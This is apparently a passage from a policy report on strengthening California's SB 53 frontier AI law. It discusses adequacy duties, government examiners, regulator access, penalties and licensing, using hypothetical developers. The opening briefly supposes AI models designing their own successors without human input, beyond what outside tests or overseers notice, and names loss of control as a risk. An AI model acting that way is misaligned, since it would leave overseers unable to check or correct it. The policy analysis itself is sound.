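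The last recommendation would let the state cap the development and use of *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. If each model could produce a better one within weeks, a developer's tests might describe a model it had already replaced, and nobody outside the company might notice. A cap would have to limit something measurable, such as the share of computing power that a company devotes to research by AI systems working alone. Eight days before the agency's report, Singer and colleagues wrote that California would have to respond to this problem.

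Supporters included Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who promised to act quickly after taking office in January and said AI companies "do not get to grade their own safety". Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the report "excellent". AVERI, a non-profit that works on auditing AI developers, wanted a special session of the legislature or action under existing powers. Reich said that a developer's cafeteria gets more oversight for its sandwiches than the developer gets for its models. English food law, at least, supports his point, because it requires a café's food safety plan to be adequate.

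Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) took these comments from the governor's own releases, so they are a poor guide to the resistance a bill would meet. The industry's earlier positions are a better guide. Its trade associations opposed SB 813 when the bill would have created a commission to write standards. At the end of September, the heads of leading AI companies met President Trump and endorsed a federal approach that favours self-regulation, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026).

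### Government examiners

In *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) sets out a detailed plan for judging adequacy at the federal level. The plan distinguishes "compliance assurance", which means checking whether a developer follows its framework, from "adequacy assurance", which means checking whether the framework meets minimum federal standards. Birch would fail the compliance check and Cedar the adequacy check.

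Government examiners would do all the checking at first. They would test models and watch each developer's safety practices continuously, as the Federal Reserve does with the largest banks. Accredited private firms might later take over much of the compliance checking, but the government would always judge whether the frameworks are adequate. This division is sensible. A private firm with access and patience can check that Birch waited four weeks, but the government should decide whether four weeks is enough, because that means deciding how much risk the public should bear.

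Each framework would have to explain why the developer's tests are sufficient and state when the developer would stop development or deployment. In an emergency, senior officials could halt a model immediately. Their order would lapse after 72 hours unless they asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of severe harm that was present or imminent. The scheme would end after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

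Two features of ARI's proposal go beyond what the nuclear comparison supports. First, if examiners and a developer disagreed about whether a protection was adequate, the developer would have to halt further development or deployment until they settled it. An examiner with a weak objection could therefore delay a useful model for months. Second, the required margin of safety could never fall below an earlier level. This would stop companies from reducing the margin under commercial pressure, but it could lock in a margin that later turned out to be needlessly wide.

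In another respect, ARI asks for less than British law, because a developer that met the federal minimum would not have to reduce the risk further, even if it could do so cheaply.

### Rewriting SB 53's opening sentence

SB 53 now requires a large developer to write, implement, comply with and publish a framework that describes its approach to ten topics. The simplest amendment would insert "adequate" before "framework". But a court might take this to mean an adequate document, one that covers all ten topics in reasonable detail, and Cedar could write one in a week. The word needs to apply to what the developer does:

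> A large frontier developer shall make and implement adequate arrangements for managing catastrophic risk from its frontier models, and shall publish and comply with a frontier AI framework that describes and justifies those arrangements.

The ten topics would follow as before. Birch would still be in breach for departing from its framework, and Cedar would now be in breach as well. Several other parts of the Act would have to change to make the new duty work.

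| Part of SB 53 | At present | With the new duty |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions | No test of adequacy | A test, such as reducing risk as far as is reasonably practicable |
| Changing the framework | Publish a material change and a justification within 30 days | The arrangements must remain adequate from the day of the change |
| Penalties | Four grounds, none for inadequate protections | A fifth ground, for failing to make or implement adequate arrangements |
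| Redacted text | The developer keeps it for five years | The regulator can read it on request |
| Incident reports | Mostly for injury or enormous damage | Also for near misses in which an important protection failed |

The duty to comply with the framework would need an exception for departures that make the public safer, provided that the developer reports them. Suppose Alder promises in its framework to allow four weeks of outside testing before it changes a filter, and on the second day the testers find a flaw that attackers are already using. Alder should fix the flaw immediately, but doing so would break its promise.

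Requiring frameworks to be adequate would strengthen whistleblower protection without changing its wording. An engineer who reported that Cedar's quiz was worthless would be reporting a breach of the law, and California's general labour law protects such reports.

The amended Act would also have to establish who judges whether a framework is adequate. If the Attorney General remained the only enforcer, a court would judge Cedar's arrangements, but only after the release and with paid experts on both sides. A technical regulator could read the framework before the release and order improvements, leaving the Attorney General to sue companies that refused. The Government Operations Agency could take on this role, since it will already be choosing verifiers under SB 813. A proposed ballot measure called instead for an independent California AI Safety Commission with authority over frontier companies.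 The Legislative Analyst's Office's *Fiscal Impact Estimate Report* (2026) examined the proposal in January.

The Act would also need to assign the burden of proof. Otherwise, the state would have to prove that Cedar's protections were inadequate, although Cedar would hold nearly all the evidence. British law makes the employer prove that it did what was reasonably practicable.

The regulator would need the power to issue guidance, with a status like that of "relevant good practice" in Britain. A short first edition might state that a written quiz is not enough to rule out biological risk, that terms of service do not count as protection against someone who means to break them, and that outside testers need enough time to attack a filter properly. Few large developers would have to change much to meet those three points.

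Giving officials *access* would cost the most. They would need the unredacted framework, the test results behind it, the model, and staff who can repeat the tests. Illinois's rule on what an auditor may see is a useful starting point, but a regulator should not have to accept a developer's limits on taking notes. California could pay for the staff by charging large developers, as New York will.

Finally, the current maximum penalty of $1 million could cost Cedar less than the protections the regulator ordered. The state would need either larger penalties, perhaps tied to revenue as in the EU, or the power to keep the model off the market until Cedar complied.

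### Permission before release

The redrafted sentence would let a developer release a model without prior approval and be held accountable afterwards, whereas a licensing law would require approval first. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for something close to licensing in a June 2026 essay that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes. He compared frontier models to aircraft and proposed that qualified third parties test them for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Under his proposal, the authorities could block or reverse the release of a model that did not meet high safety standards.

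Under Anthropic's accompanying proposal, outside evaluators would see a developer's unredacted risk report, use its most capable models and question its staff. They would then publish a review covering the rigour of the developer's analysis and any disagreement with its estimate of the risk. Such a review could expose Cedar's quiz, which an Illinois audit could not, because the evaluator would judge the analysis as well as the developer's compliance.

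The comparison with aircraft is weak because aviation regulators certify new aircraft against detailed standards built up over decades, and nobody has written equivalent standards for frontier models. Anthropic itself argued in 2024 that it was not obvious which standards would work, and that the way to find out was to try a testing scheme and learn from it. A licensing law passed now would have to either wait for those standards or let officials decide case by case. Critics may also suspect the motives of a leading developer that asks for licensing, since it already has the staff and test results to get a licence and a new competitor may not.

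The federal government already decides on releases more or less case by case. ARI complains that the Trump administration regularly prevents releases "based on unspecified criteria". A statutory licence would at least give companies published criteria and a right of appeal.

A law could require a safety case without requiring a licence. The redrafted sentence would in effect do this, because a developer would have to justify its arrangements as well as describe them. ARI's plan would require a similar explanation of the developer's tests. To avoid paperwork like the Nimrod safety case, the law could require a separate short case for each serious risk, signed by a named executive, and let the regulator reject any of them.
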